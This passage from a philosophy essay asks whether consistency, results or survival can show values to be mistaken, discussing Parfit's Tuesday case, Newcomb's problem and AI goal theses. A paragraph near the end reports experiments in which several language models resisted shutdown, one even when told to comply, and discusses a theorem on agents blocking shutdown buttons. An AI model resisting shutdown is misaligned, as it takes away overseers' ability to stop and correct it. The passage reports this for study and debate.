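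Circular preferences raise the same problem. To show that they fail the test, Fullhart and Martinez assume that preferring one thing to another involves believing that it is better. Three options can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and each ranking makes at least one of the agent's three beliefs false, as does any ranking with ties. But Mr. S. can answer that he prefers the assistant's job to the full professor's without thinking it better in any sense that could be true or false. Maurice has an even easier answer. If he believes that a cowardly holiday at home is worse than an honourable one, all his beliefs can be true together, and the critic must again ask whether "home" is one option or two.

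### Pain on future Tuesdays

Some values are strange but not inconsistent, however they are described. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He knows that the agony will be just as bad, that he will be the one to feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

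Parfit thinks that this man is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, even though he has no false beliefs and his preferences at any given time fit together. On Parfit's view, the way pain feels gives everyone a reason to avoid it, and a pain is just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit is defending the Critical version of the present-aims theory, on which some aims are irrational in themselves. The example helps his case because a requirement of consistency wouldn't rule out the man's preferences.

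The philosopher Sharon Street replied in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, where she argued that a person's reasons ultimately depend on that person's own evaluative attitudes. Someone can be mistaken about what she has reason to do if she has the facts wrong or if her conclusion doesn't follow from what she values. But if her values are coherent and she knows the facts, there is no further standard she could fail to meet. On this view, if the man's indifference survives full information and careful thought, he makes no mistake in choosing the agony.

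Street also argues that the man seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, sets out Street's two readings of the story. On the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's telling. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he tries desperately to get out of it. This resembles the nobleman's quarrel with his older self, except that it happens every week. Chappell says it is almost as if a new agent took over the man's body each Tuesday. People may then be reacting to how Monday's man treats Tuesday's man, which is closer to cruelty than to irrationality.

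On the second reading, the man is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. Street calls him Indy and supposes that he is naturally like this. Every Tuesday he notices his pain but isn't troubled by it, much as a monk might stay calm while touching hot coals. It therefore seems sensible of him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really care about Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that his pain had stopped bothering him, and work out that it was Tuesday. Indy prefers to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as almost everyone does. A proper test needs a man who has the same psychology all week and whose preference is about Tuesday as such. Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine. Before the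 Tuesday suffering, the machine would make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. Choosing Wednesday would show that Indy was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to Street's way of making the man seem sane, because changing what the pain is like can't show whether the date alone could matter to someone. But Chappell relies on intuition, as he says himself, when he concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as ever. A man who chooses the machine on Tuesday may have consistent preferences. He could even say that he will scream only because he will falsely believe it is Wednesday.

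A critic might call the man's preference arbitrary and argue that people should avoid arbitrary distinctions in their aims, as scientists avoid them in their theories. But people make many distinctions that they can't justify to an outsider, and most of them seem harmless. To condemn the man's distinction, the critic has to say that a difference in the day of the week can't make it rational to prefer one pain to another. This is Broome's limit on splitting options, which a Humean doesn't have to accept.

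### The coherent Caligula

The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays harms only himself, but Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula whose single aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs, his preferences aren't circular, and he chooses his means well. He also passes Fullhart and Martinez's test, since there is a possible world in which he has made everyone else suffer horribly. Their second version of the test, which counts a desire as satisfied if its object is desirable, doesn't obviously change the result. Most people are sure that such suffering is never desirable, but logic alone does not prove it.

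Caligula's victims really do suffer, so redescribing the case can't make it less troubling. On Street's view, he has good reason to torture them. Other people still have every reason to stop him, because their reasons depend on their own values rather than his, so the view is not a defence of torture. Street's conclusion about Caligula also doesn't apply to most cruel people. Unlike Gibbard's Caligula, who wants only to torture others, a real tyrant probably wants to be safe and admired, and may be fond of somebody, so a critic can often show that his cruelty frustrates other things he wants.

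Parfit would say that Caligula ignores the strongest reasons there are, which come from what his victims' pain is like. People who agree with Parfit need not treat every unusual aim as a mistake. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* assumes that value exists independently of anyone's attitudes, but argues that people can still properly care about different things because they are able to notice different parts of that value. It compares them to visitors in a professor's study. The janitor sees a banana skin in the wrong bin, and a botanist sees a rare orchid. Both are really there, but a student who sees small pink elephants is hallucinating. Similarly, the collector may see value in old bottles that her brother misses, while Caligula sees value where there is none.

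This way of telling harmless eccentrics from monsters is attractive, but using it requires already knowing what is valuable. The paper says that it won't persuade anyone who is not already some kind of realist. If Caligula asks by what standard his aim is mistaken, the only answer is that suffering is bad whether or not he minds it. This may well be true, but it is an external standard, and nothing he accepts commits him to it.

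Consistency can rule out some sets of values, provided that the agent has settled what its aims are and which differences matter to it. It can't rule out any single aim, because an agent whose aims conflict can restore consistency by giving up any one of them. Suppose that Caligula wanted everyone else to suffer as much as possible but also wanted his sister to be happy. He could become consistent either by no longer wanting her to suffer or by no longer wanting her to be happy.

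## Can results show which way of choosing is better?

A critic who can't find an inconsistency in an agent's preferences can still compare the agent's results with other people's. If two people want the same thing and one regularly gets far more of it, the other seems to be doing something wrong. This comparison doesn't help against Caligula, because his critics don't want what he wants. It should be most useful when everyone agrees on the aim, yet philosophers have spent decades arguing about a game in which every player wants as much money as possible.

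### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. In this game, a player sees two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take only the opaque box, or she can take both. The day before, a predictor forecast what she would do. He put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. He is right 99% of the time about both kinds of player, and she knows all this.

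People who take one box find the million 99 times out of 100, so they average $990,000. People who take both usually get $1,000, but one time in a hundred they get $1,001,000:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These averages seem to settle the matter in favor of taking one box. But the predictor made his decision yesterday, so the player is already in one of two situations:

| | The opaque box holds $1 million | The opaque box is empty |
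|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either situation, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more.

The two arguments correspond to two theories. Both recommend the choice with the highest expected utility, but they calculate it with different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the million is there given that she makes a particular choice, which is 99% if she takes one box and 1% if she takes both. Evidentialists therefore take one box. Causal decision theory uses the same probability for both choices, since she can no longer affect whether the million is there. If that probability is *p*, one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,000 more, so causalists take both.

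Evidentialists will take one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a moderately good predictor could exist today, and that people who met one should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. She then couldn't tell whether she was the real player or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would determine what went into the box. Neal concludes that even causalists should take one box in that case. The argument about riches concerns players who know that their choice comes too late to affect what is in the box.

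### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The two-boxer Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers used to taunt two-boxers with the question in his title. He replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they chose. He said they were poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Riches don't always show that someone chose well. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a conversation between Erica, an evidentialist, and Chloe, a causalist, who have both played a version of the game with two transparent boxes. The predictor had left the larger prize out of Erica's boxes, and she took both. Another player, Fred, saw $1 million in one box and $1,000 in the other, and took only the million. Erica agrees that Fred gave up $1,000 for nothing, although he left much richer than she did.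 She says it is unfair to compare her winnings with Fred's because they knew different things when they chose, whereas she and Chloe knew the same things when they played with an opaque box.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the claim that the game rewards irrationality. They argue that the game "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents, because the predictor responds to what people choose and not to how they decide. This is true, but Lewis can accept it and say that the predictor rewards an irrational choice. The two sides still disagree about whether that choice is irrational.

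Lewis wanted one-boxers to concede at least that a good predictor could make rational people poor, whichever theory of rationality is correct. He tried to describe a predictor who rewards choices that are irrational by evidentialist standards, but the description contradicted itself. Once the predictor convinces people that a choice brings a million, making that choice is excellent evidence of getting a million, so it is rational by evidentialist standards. One-boxers can therefore consistently deny that people who know the rules could expect to lose by being rational. Lewis admitted with regret that "it's a standoff".

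### Who should we compare?

Suppose that 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and that the predictor makes one mistake about each group. Sorting the players by what was in their opaque boxes gives a surprising result:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box held $1 million | 99 people with $1,000,000 each | 1 person with $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box was empty | 1 person with nothing | 99 people with $1,000 each |

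In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do far better overall, although two-boxers do better whatever the boxes contain. The causalist's reply is that evidentialists tend to face better situations, but causalists get more out of any given situation, as Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*.

In the blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which causalists choose from a five-star menu and evidentialists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but nobody would take this as evidence for their theory. Results are evidence only if people face the same choice, and it isn't obvious what makes two choices the same. Schwarz thinks everything outside the players' control has to be the same, including the contents of the box. The philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks the players only need the same information.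 Schwarz admits he can't defend his answer without assuming that causalists are right, and says Ahmed is in the same position.

Adam Bales explains why a neutral answer is hard to find. In one of his examples, people press one of two buttons, labelled "black" and "blonde". Black-haired people win $1 million if they press the button that matches their hair, blonde people win $100 if they do, and anyone who presses the wrong button wins nothing. People who press "black" end up far richer on average, but a blonde person would be foolish to copy them. Bales therefore proposes that a comparison is fair only if people's circumstances are alike except for their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to.

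Both sides can accept this rule, but they will apply it differently. If a choice makes a difference only to what it causes, the million is the one-boxers' good luck, and comparing them with two-boxers is unfair. If a choice also makes a difference to what it is evidence for, the million counts in the one-boxers' favor. The critic can't say which is right without first choosing between the two theories, so Bales concludes that the argument ends in deadlock.

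Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden offer a game that they think escapes this deadlock. A perfect predictor fills three crates, and people who take crate A get $1 million. Hare and Hedden argue that causalists will reason their way to crate C and find all three crates empty. The causalists then don't do better on either comparison, because every choice among three empty crates is equally bad. Bales replies that this tie is no objection to causalists, because they couldn't have won anything whatever they did. He seems right, since the critic still has to compare them with people whose crates were full.

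Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, disputes the claim that two-boxers have no opportunity to get the million. Jones can press a button marked M, which normally does nothing, or one marked O, which pays $1,000. Black wants everyone who presses M to get $1 million. A chip in Jones's brain can detect a pattern that always comes shortly before a decision to press M. If the chip detects it, Black will make both buttons pay an extra million. Jones never shows the pattern, presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because he could have pressed M and Black had left him no opportunity to press M without getting it. This relies on a contested idea from the free will debate, that Black can take away an opportunity just by being ready to intervene. A causalist can answer that Black had not changed the machine, so pressing M would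 have paid nothing.

### Games with equal chances

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, tried to find a game in which nobody could blame the result on unequal opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay and sets a light:

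| | He expects her to take it for free | He expects her to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The box holds the check | Light on | He tosses a coin |
| The box holds the invoice | He tosses a coin | Light off |

She can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it.

Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake and an evidentialist sees the light on. If she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds a check. Paying therefore gains her $3,000 for certain, while taking the box for free gains about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average and not paying loses $4,000 for certain. She will therefore pay in both cases. But before looking, she knows that buying the box loses $2,000 on average, because the coin was fair. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes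 the box for free, and loses $1,000 a game on average. A causalist takes the box for free whether the light is on or off, and gains $1,000 a game on average.

An evidentialist who could commit herself in advance would do just as well as the causalist. Wells replies that the causalist can't commit herself either, but still makes money.

Ahmed answered Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denied that the causalists win with the same opportunities and offered another case in which they do worse. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, explains Ahmed's complaint. The players start with different evidence, because the evidentialist knows that she would pay for the box after seeing the light and the causalist knows that she wouldn't. Weatherson replies that players of Newcomb's problem also have different expectations, since one-boxers expect the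 opaque box to be full and two-boxers expect it to be empty. But the two differences may not be alike, because one-boxers and two-boxers agree about what to expect given each choice, while Wells's players disagree about what will happen if they look at the light.

Weatherson describes another game that avoids this complaint. A player sees how a coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". An opponent who has already predicted her strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. If it lands heads, everyone says "Up", because "Down" pays nothing. If it lands tails, an evidentialist says "Down", which reveals the result but almost certainly pays 44. Over many games, she averages 42. A follower of a causal theory that Gallow defends always says "Up", so the opponent has to guess at random. She wins 400 when he wrongly guesses tails, and her average over all games is 127.

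Weatherson doesn't conclude that the causal theory is better. If the prize of 400 were only 50, neither player would have a reason to change their choices, but the causalist would average 39.5 and the evidentialist would be richer. Players can win that prize only when the coin lands heads, and in that case they agree about what to say. Who ends up richer therefore depends on the size of a prize that has nothing to do with their disagreement.

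Causalists can also end up poorer in cases that are harder to excuse. In another of Gallow's games, envelope Y holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if he expected her to take X. He is right 90% of the time, so people who take X average $10 and people who take Y always get $20. Chloe eventually decides that she should take X, because she measures each choice by how much more the other envelope would have paid. On average, people who take X would have got $10 more by taking Y, while people who take Y would have got $70 more by taking X. By the same measure, one-boxers waste $1,000. Chloe compares the people who take Y to an heir who is richer but invests badly, and says that rational people create wealth but do not always end up with the most.

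The comparison with an heir is reasonable, but it seems odd to call a method successful when it predictably earns half as much as the alternative, and Erica is not persuaded.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a simpler case in which results seem to count against evidentialists. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. They show him a light in each of two rounds, usually red if he is going to be tortured and usually green if not, and erase his memory in between. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. He is sure that he will choose the same way each time. An evidentialist pays, because if he pays now, he may have already paid to rig the light he is seeing, which makes it weaker evidence that he will be tortured. In one version, paying lowers his estimate of the chance of torture from 90% to about 87%. But the captors torture people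 who pay exactly as often as people who don't. Paying looks better only if we count red-light sightings instead of people, and there is no good reason to count that way.

### Testing methods instead of choices

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes judging methods of choosing by their average success across different problems, much as researchers test a drug. The test should exclude the effects of false beliefs and limited time to think, as well as problems that punish people just for holding a particular theory. Poisoning everyone who takes a drug, similarly, wouldn't show that the drug is ineffective.

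By this standard, it is better to have a method that leads to taking one box. But evidentialists do badly in other games. If both boxes are transparent, they take both, as causalists do, so the predictor leaves them only the $1,000. People who would leave the visible $1,000 behind usually find the million. Greene also wants a method that lets people smoke in an imaginary case where smoking is harmless but a single condition causes both smoking and cancer. He examines methods based on the work of Gauthier, McClennen and Christopher Meacham, and finds none of them fully satisfactory. For example, McClennen's resolute choosers take one box only if they resolved to do so before the prediction, but players of the standard game get no warning.

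Greene recognises that this proposal shifts the disagreement to which hypothetical change to consider. Causalists ask what would happen if a player chose differently after the prediction, while he asks what would happen if she had a different method, which could change the prediction too. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance, and proposes measuring how well a population would do if everyone had to follow a given theory. On this measure, which theory does better in Newcomb's problem depends on how far people's theories determine the predictions about them. Averaging over many problems also requires deciding which problems to include and how much weight to give each. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem.

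The forum post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things "better" could mean here and concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best. That conclusion goes further than the examples support, because something else could settle the question even if success does not.

A critic who judges someone's values by results has the same difficulty, whether he counts money, bottles or years of survival. Suppose that last week a dealer sent a hundred antique bottles to everyone he expected to turn down a free one today. He knew that the collector could never refuse a bottle, so he sent her nothing, and today she takes the free one. Her brother, who doesn't care about bottles, received a hundred and turns down the free one. Her love of bottles has left her with ninety-nine fewer than her brother, because it led the dealer to send her nothing, and in that sense it is indirectly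 self-defeating. But anyone who received nothing last week and refused the free bottle today has one fewer than she does. To show that she was wrong to take it, the critic has to explain why she should compare herself with her brother rather than with people who were also sent nothing.

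## Is survival a standard every agent must accept?

People can argue endlessly about whom to compare the collector with, but some critics think the dispute will be settled by whose values last. If people like her leave few descendants and win few converts, eventually nobody will want old bottles. These critics hold that values are self-defeating if they lead to the disappearance of the people who hold them. The argument is attractive because an agent has to exist to do almost anything, so it seems that everyone must want to survive, whatever else they want.

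A critic who argues this way predicts which values will last and also judges the others mistaken. Much of the recent debate about the prediction concerns artificial intelligence, since a designed mind could have aims that evolution would never produce. That debate began with two theses about what such minds would want.

### Intelligence and final aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and choosing means. A brilliant machine could therefore have no final goal except counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about which agents could exist, and Bostrom notes that it might still be hard to give a machine a particular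 goal. He also allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis doesn't imply that all aims are equally good. Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is irrational. He needs only the weaker claim that such a man could be extremely good at getting what he wants.

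Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it survives. A machine that cared only about paperclips would therefore usually protect itself, even if it did not value survival for its own sake.

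### Will selection choose the aims?

The philosopher Nick Land disagrees with Bostrom. In a post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land opposes the idea that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence". He argues that what Bostrom calls means are the only final aims that matter in the long run, because nature has never produced a final aim except by exaggerating a means. For instance, a taste for sweet things once helped people to get enough food, and now they want sweets for their own sake. Land thinks the most powerful of these aims is to become more intelligent. He expects a machine that only improves its own intelligence to defeat any machine that also has to serve another goal.

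Land also has an argument that does not depend on who wins. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would give him a desire to murder. He turns it down, since taking it would lead to deaths that he now wants to prevent. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks refusing this pill would be self-undermining, because a better mind would be better at solving any problem, and because anyone who gives reasons for refusing is already relying on thought. But a better mind works on the problems it cares about, so if Gandhi wants to end violence, a brilliant successor who doesn't mind violence won't help. Gandhi can work this out by thinking, without believing that more intelligence is worth having whatever it does to his values.

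*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay that draws on Land, accepts that reasoning alone can't force an agent to adopt an aim. It also accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, so it doesn't dispute Bostrom's thesis as he stated it. It argues against "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary goals would remain a plausible outcome after machines had been through training, competition and repeated changes to their own design. It argues that as a paperclip maker learned more physics, it would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip in its new picture of the world. It would also have to resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable. Its rivals might not have these burdens, and if competition were ruthless, even a small handicap could destroy the paperclip maker.

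Defenders of orthogonality reply that a paperclip maker can pursue intelligence as a means for as long as it needs to. The essay answers that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up under reflection and surprise. But an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake seems to face a similar burden, since it would have to keep working out what counted as intelligence. The essay also doesn't estimate how large the paperclip maker's handicap would be. One reader objected that ants do very well because they are closely adapted to their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat a few brilliant ones.

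The objection about competition that the essay takes most seriously is that one agent might win early and then prevent any further contest. The essay replies that this agent would still have to think hard to stay in control, repair itself and police its descendants. That is probably true, but it only gives the winner a reason to want intelligence as a means, as Bostrom already held.

The essay cites human history as evidence that intelligence transforms the aims it starts with. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, yet they invented contraception, built monasteries and, in some cases, became so obsessed with chess that it ruined their lives. The inference is plausible, but the examples are better evidence that aims change than that they converge, since we would hardly expect contraception or monasteries if intelligence steered people towards the aims that spread best.

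Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a position of this kind in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She argues against Eliezer Yudkowsky's stronger version of orthogonality, which holds that no goal is harder for an intelligent agent to have than another, except to the extent that it is harder to compute how to pursue it. She also rejects the "diagonal" view she associates with Land, that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks greater intelligence tends to change what agents value. For instance, an animal that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as a mathematician does. But she doubts that intelligence would lead every agent to the same aim, because she sees nothing incoherent in a paperclip maker.

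Taylor guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is only about three degrees from Land's diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what the number would measure. One reader guessed sixty degrees. Evidence about how the aims of more capable agents change could help settle this disagreement, but it wouldn't show whether an agent should welcome the change.

### Cultures with too few children

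The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar argument about human cultures. The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs it from a talk he gave in 2024. Hanson thinks that competition between cultures does more to make them adaptive than changes within each culture, and that competition between species likewise matters more than evolution within them. Over the last few centuries, many separate cultures have merged into far fewer, and war and famine have become less common. The remaining cultures still change, but selection weeds out far fewer of the harmful changes. Hanson therefore expects them to drift into values that don't help them survive, and his main evidence is falling fertility.

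Hanson's argument is compatible with both of Bostrom's theses. It requires that intelligent people can hold values that are bad for their culture's survival. His example of a more adaptive culture is the Amish and Mennonites, religious communities whose numbers he says are doubling every twenty years. A population that kept doubling at that rate would grow 32-fold in a century and more than a thousandfold in two. Hanson thinks they could become dominant in a few centuries, after a long period of population decline with little innovation and a loss of liberal values.

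Much smaller differences in growth can have a similar effect if they last. Suppose that two populations start with 1,000 people each. One grows by 2% a generation and the other stays the same size. After *t* generations, the growing population's share of the total is

1.02<sup>*t*</sup> / (1.02<sup>*t*</sup> + 1)

| Generation | Growing population | Stable population | Growing population's share |
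|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 50 | 2,692 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 100 | 7,245 | 1,000 | 88% |
| 200 | 52,485 | 1,000 | 98% |

If each population has its own values, the model predicts that most people will eventually hold the growing population's values, assuming that growth rates stay the same and children keep their parents' values. If 3% of each new generation in the growing population defected to the other, the growing population would shrink by about 1% a generation, and the stable one would grow. Monasteries have lasted for centuries by recruiting other people's children. A reader of the post about Hanson expects something similar among the Amish, with liberal groups splitting off as the Amish population grows.

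Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't refute the stable population's values. After 100 generations, that population still has 1,000 people, who may be living exactly as they want to. Their share has fallen from 50% to 12%, but that is a failure only if they wanted a larger share. The formula doesn't include either population's values, and the growing population might just have better land. Suppose that land then deteriorated and the growing population began to shrink by 2% a generation. After another 100 generations, its share would be down to 49%. A critic who judged values by population share would have to say that the stable population's values were mistaken at generation 100 and slightly better than the other population's at generation 200.

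The critic's case is stronger if a population dies out altogether. Even then, its members have failed by their own standard only if they wanted their way of life to outlast them, or wanted something else that depended on that.

The post makes much the same objection to Hanson. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection between cultures is working normally, and an observer who cared only about adaptation would have nothing to regret. But Hanson regrets the loss of liberty and innovation, which his own culture values. In a comment on the post, he agreed that the worry is about losing what "we value" in our culture. He compared us to Romans who liked their culture and should have wanted to stop Christian culture from replacing it. He said he talks about the view from outside to make people see that their culture is under threat.

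Understood this way, Hanson's argument uses an internal standard. If his forecast is right, liberals who want liberal societies to exist in 300 years have a reason to worry about fertility. The forecast is uncertain, because birth rates may recover and growing communities may change. Someone who only wants to live freely now can accept the whole forecast and still have no reason to change her values.

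### Which aims need survivors?

Some agents achieve their aims by ceasing to exist. For example, a caretaker government whose only aim is to give way to an elected one succeeds when it hands over power and dissolves, and would fail if it stayed in office. The fact that caretaker governments never last is therefore not an objection to them.

Gallow gives a starker example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Sia is a superintelligent agent whose only goal is her own death, and she has an opportunity to bring it about immediately. It would plainly be irrational for her to protect herself instead. Taylor suggests, in a comment on her own post, that people who think a paperclip maker could be perfectly rational might still rule out an "especially stupid" goal, such as "die as fast as possible". But if Sia's goal is stupid, it can't be because she is failing to achieve it.

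Other aims do require survivors. Imagine a religious order whose members want someone to say a certain prayer sincerely every day forever. They have no children and are too protective of the prayer to teach it to outsiders, so it will stop when the last member dies. If their devotion to the prayer makes them this protective, their aim is indirectly self-defeating, and a critic can show them this without questioning whether the prayer is worth saying.

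Survival matters to the order because of what its members want. No member needs to survive personally, since each can die content if someone else will carry on. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, distinguishes between whoever does the work, the care that directs it, and what is cared about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, these are the guard, the parents' care, and the children. The parents could replace the guard without loss. They might even accept their own deaths, and the end of their caring, if this would keep the children safe. "Survival" could mean the survival of any of the three, so a critic who appeals to it has to say which one the agent's aim requires.

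### How strong is the link?

A critic might accept these exceptions and say that nearly every other agent has a reason to survive. Gallow objects that Bostrom moves too quickly from what would be useful to have to what it is rational to pursue. Having a billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because the time it would take and the risk of failure make it a bad plan. Protecting itself can also take an agent more time or effort than survival is worth to it. If Sia's only goal were to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, time spent making herself safer would delay the milk.

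To find out how far rationality alone favors survival, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what Sia wants. He represents her desires by giving each possible outcome a random number, which is higher the more she likes the outcome. The numbers are independent of each other and have the same average for every outcome, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. If Sia has to choose between staying active and shutting down, she is then as likely to prefer one as the other. This is because any set of desires that favors staying active can be reversed by moving each number the same distance to the other side of the average, and the reversed set favors shutting down and is just as likely.

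When there are more than two options, some become more likely than others. Gallow finds that Sia will tend to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. He also finds that she will often tend to preserve her desires, which is different from preserving herself. The tendency to seek more choices can put her life at risk. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, while many start with roulette. If nothing else distinguishes the plans and her desires are random, she will probably play roulette.

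Real agents' desires are unlikely to be random in this way. Gallow grants that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform it, and agents that want bottles, paperclips or happy grandchildren are usually more likely to get them if they stay alive. So his result is a poor guide to how often real agents will protect themselves. But it shows that the presumption in favor of survival comes from assumptions about what agents want, so a critic can't appeal to rationality alone to defend survival as a neutral standard.

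In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) makes a related point about agents with several aims. Staying active might help a machine finish its work but conflict with its respect for what people want. We can't tell whether it will try to stay active without knowing all its aims and how much weight it gives them. Thorstad also discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Given certain assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is.

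Thorstad adds that when people urgently ask a machine to shut down, they give it evidence that continuing could be disastrous. A machine that cares about avoiding disasters may then want to shut down, even if it would otherwise prefer to continue.

Experiments with language models show how hard it is to tell a desire to survive from a desire to finish a task. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models clearer instructions on how to comply, and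 the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which would give an agent mainly concerned with its own survival more reason to resist.

### Can good values lose?

Carlsmith argued in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, that good values might lose to bad ones in the long run. If surviving showed that values were right, this could never happen. He treats power and goodness as different concepts, even if they sometimes go together. People commonly think that consciousness, pleasure, beauty and concern for the weak are good, but a sufficiently intense competition might eliminate all of them as inefficient.

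Some competitions are bad for everyone. Two countries in an arms race may both prefer to have fewer weapons, and if they can trust each other, they can agree to stop. Carlsmith is more worried about cases in which one side doesn't want to stop. Many people who think about the far future rely on what Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. For example, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maker could gather resources in the same way, then use them for something better.

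The assumption fails if the winning strategy is something only one side wants to do. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to travel to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would hate to waste so much material, so a utilitarian could make a deal with it to slow down. The locusts would refuse any such deal because they want to burn things quickly. Good agents could also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, have frail people to protect, or stop to think about whether they are making a mistake.

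One response is to deny that goodness and power can diverge. Carlsmith mentions Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who saw evolution as progress towards God. He has some sympathy for a weaker version of this idea. Locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, their world would at least contain consciousness. But he sets aside the view that power is valuable for its own sake. He judges the locusts' world by what it would contain, rather than by the fact that they had won.

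Carlsmith thinks that the best futures would probably require strong limits on competition, at least against locusts. These might include a ban on creating such agents or restrictions on settling space. The limits also frighten him, because a power strong enough to enforce them could become a tyranny or stop all further growth and discovery. He compares such a power to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that they could not overthrow him. One reader, who thought Carlsmith too pessimistic about unrestricted competition, put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that leaving the locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. Both would count a victory for the locusts as a loss, though they disagree about how likely it is.

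## Does acting commit an agent to certain values?

Sia, whose only goal is her own death, has no reason to survive, but even she has to act to achieve her goal. Some philosophers have therefore looked for values that agents accept just by acting. If they found any, a critic could use them to argue against Caligula, who wants other people to suffer and whose preferences are perfectly consistent. The values would give the critic a standard that is neutral, because Caligula would accept it whenever he acted, and strong, because it would condemn his aim itself.

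### From having a purpose to respecting rights

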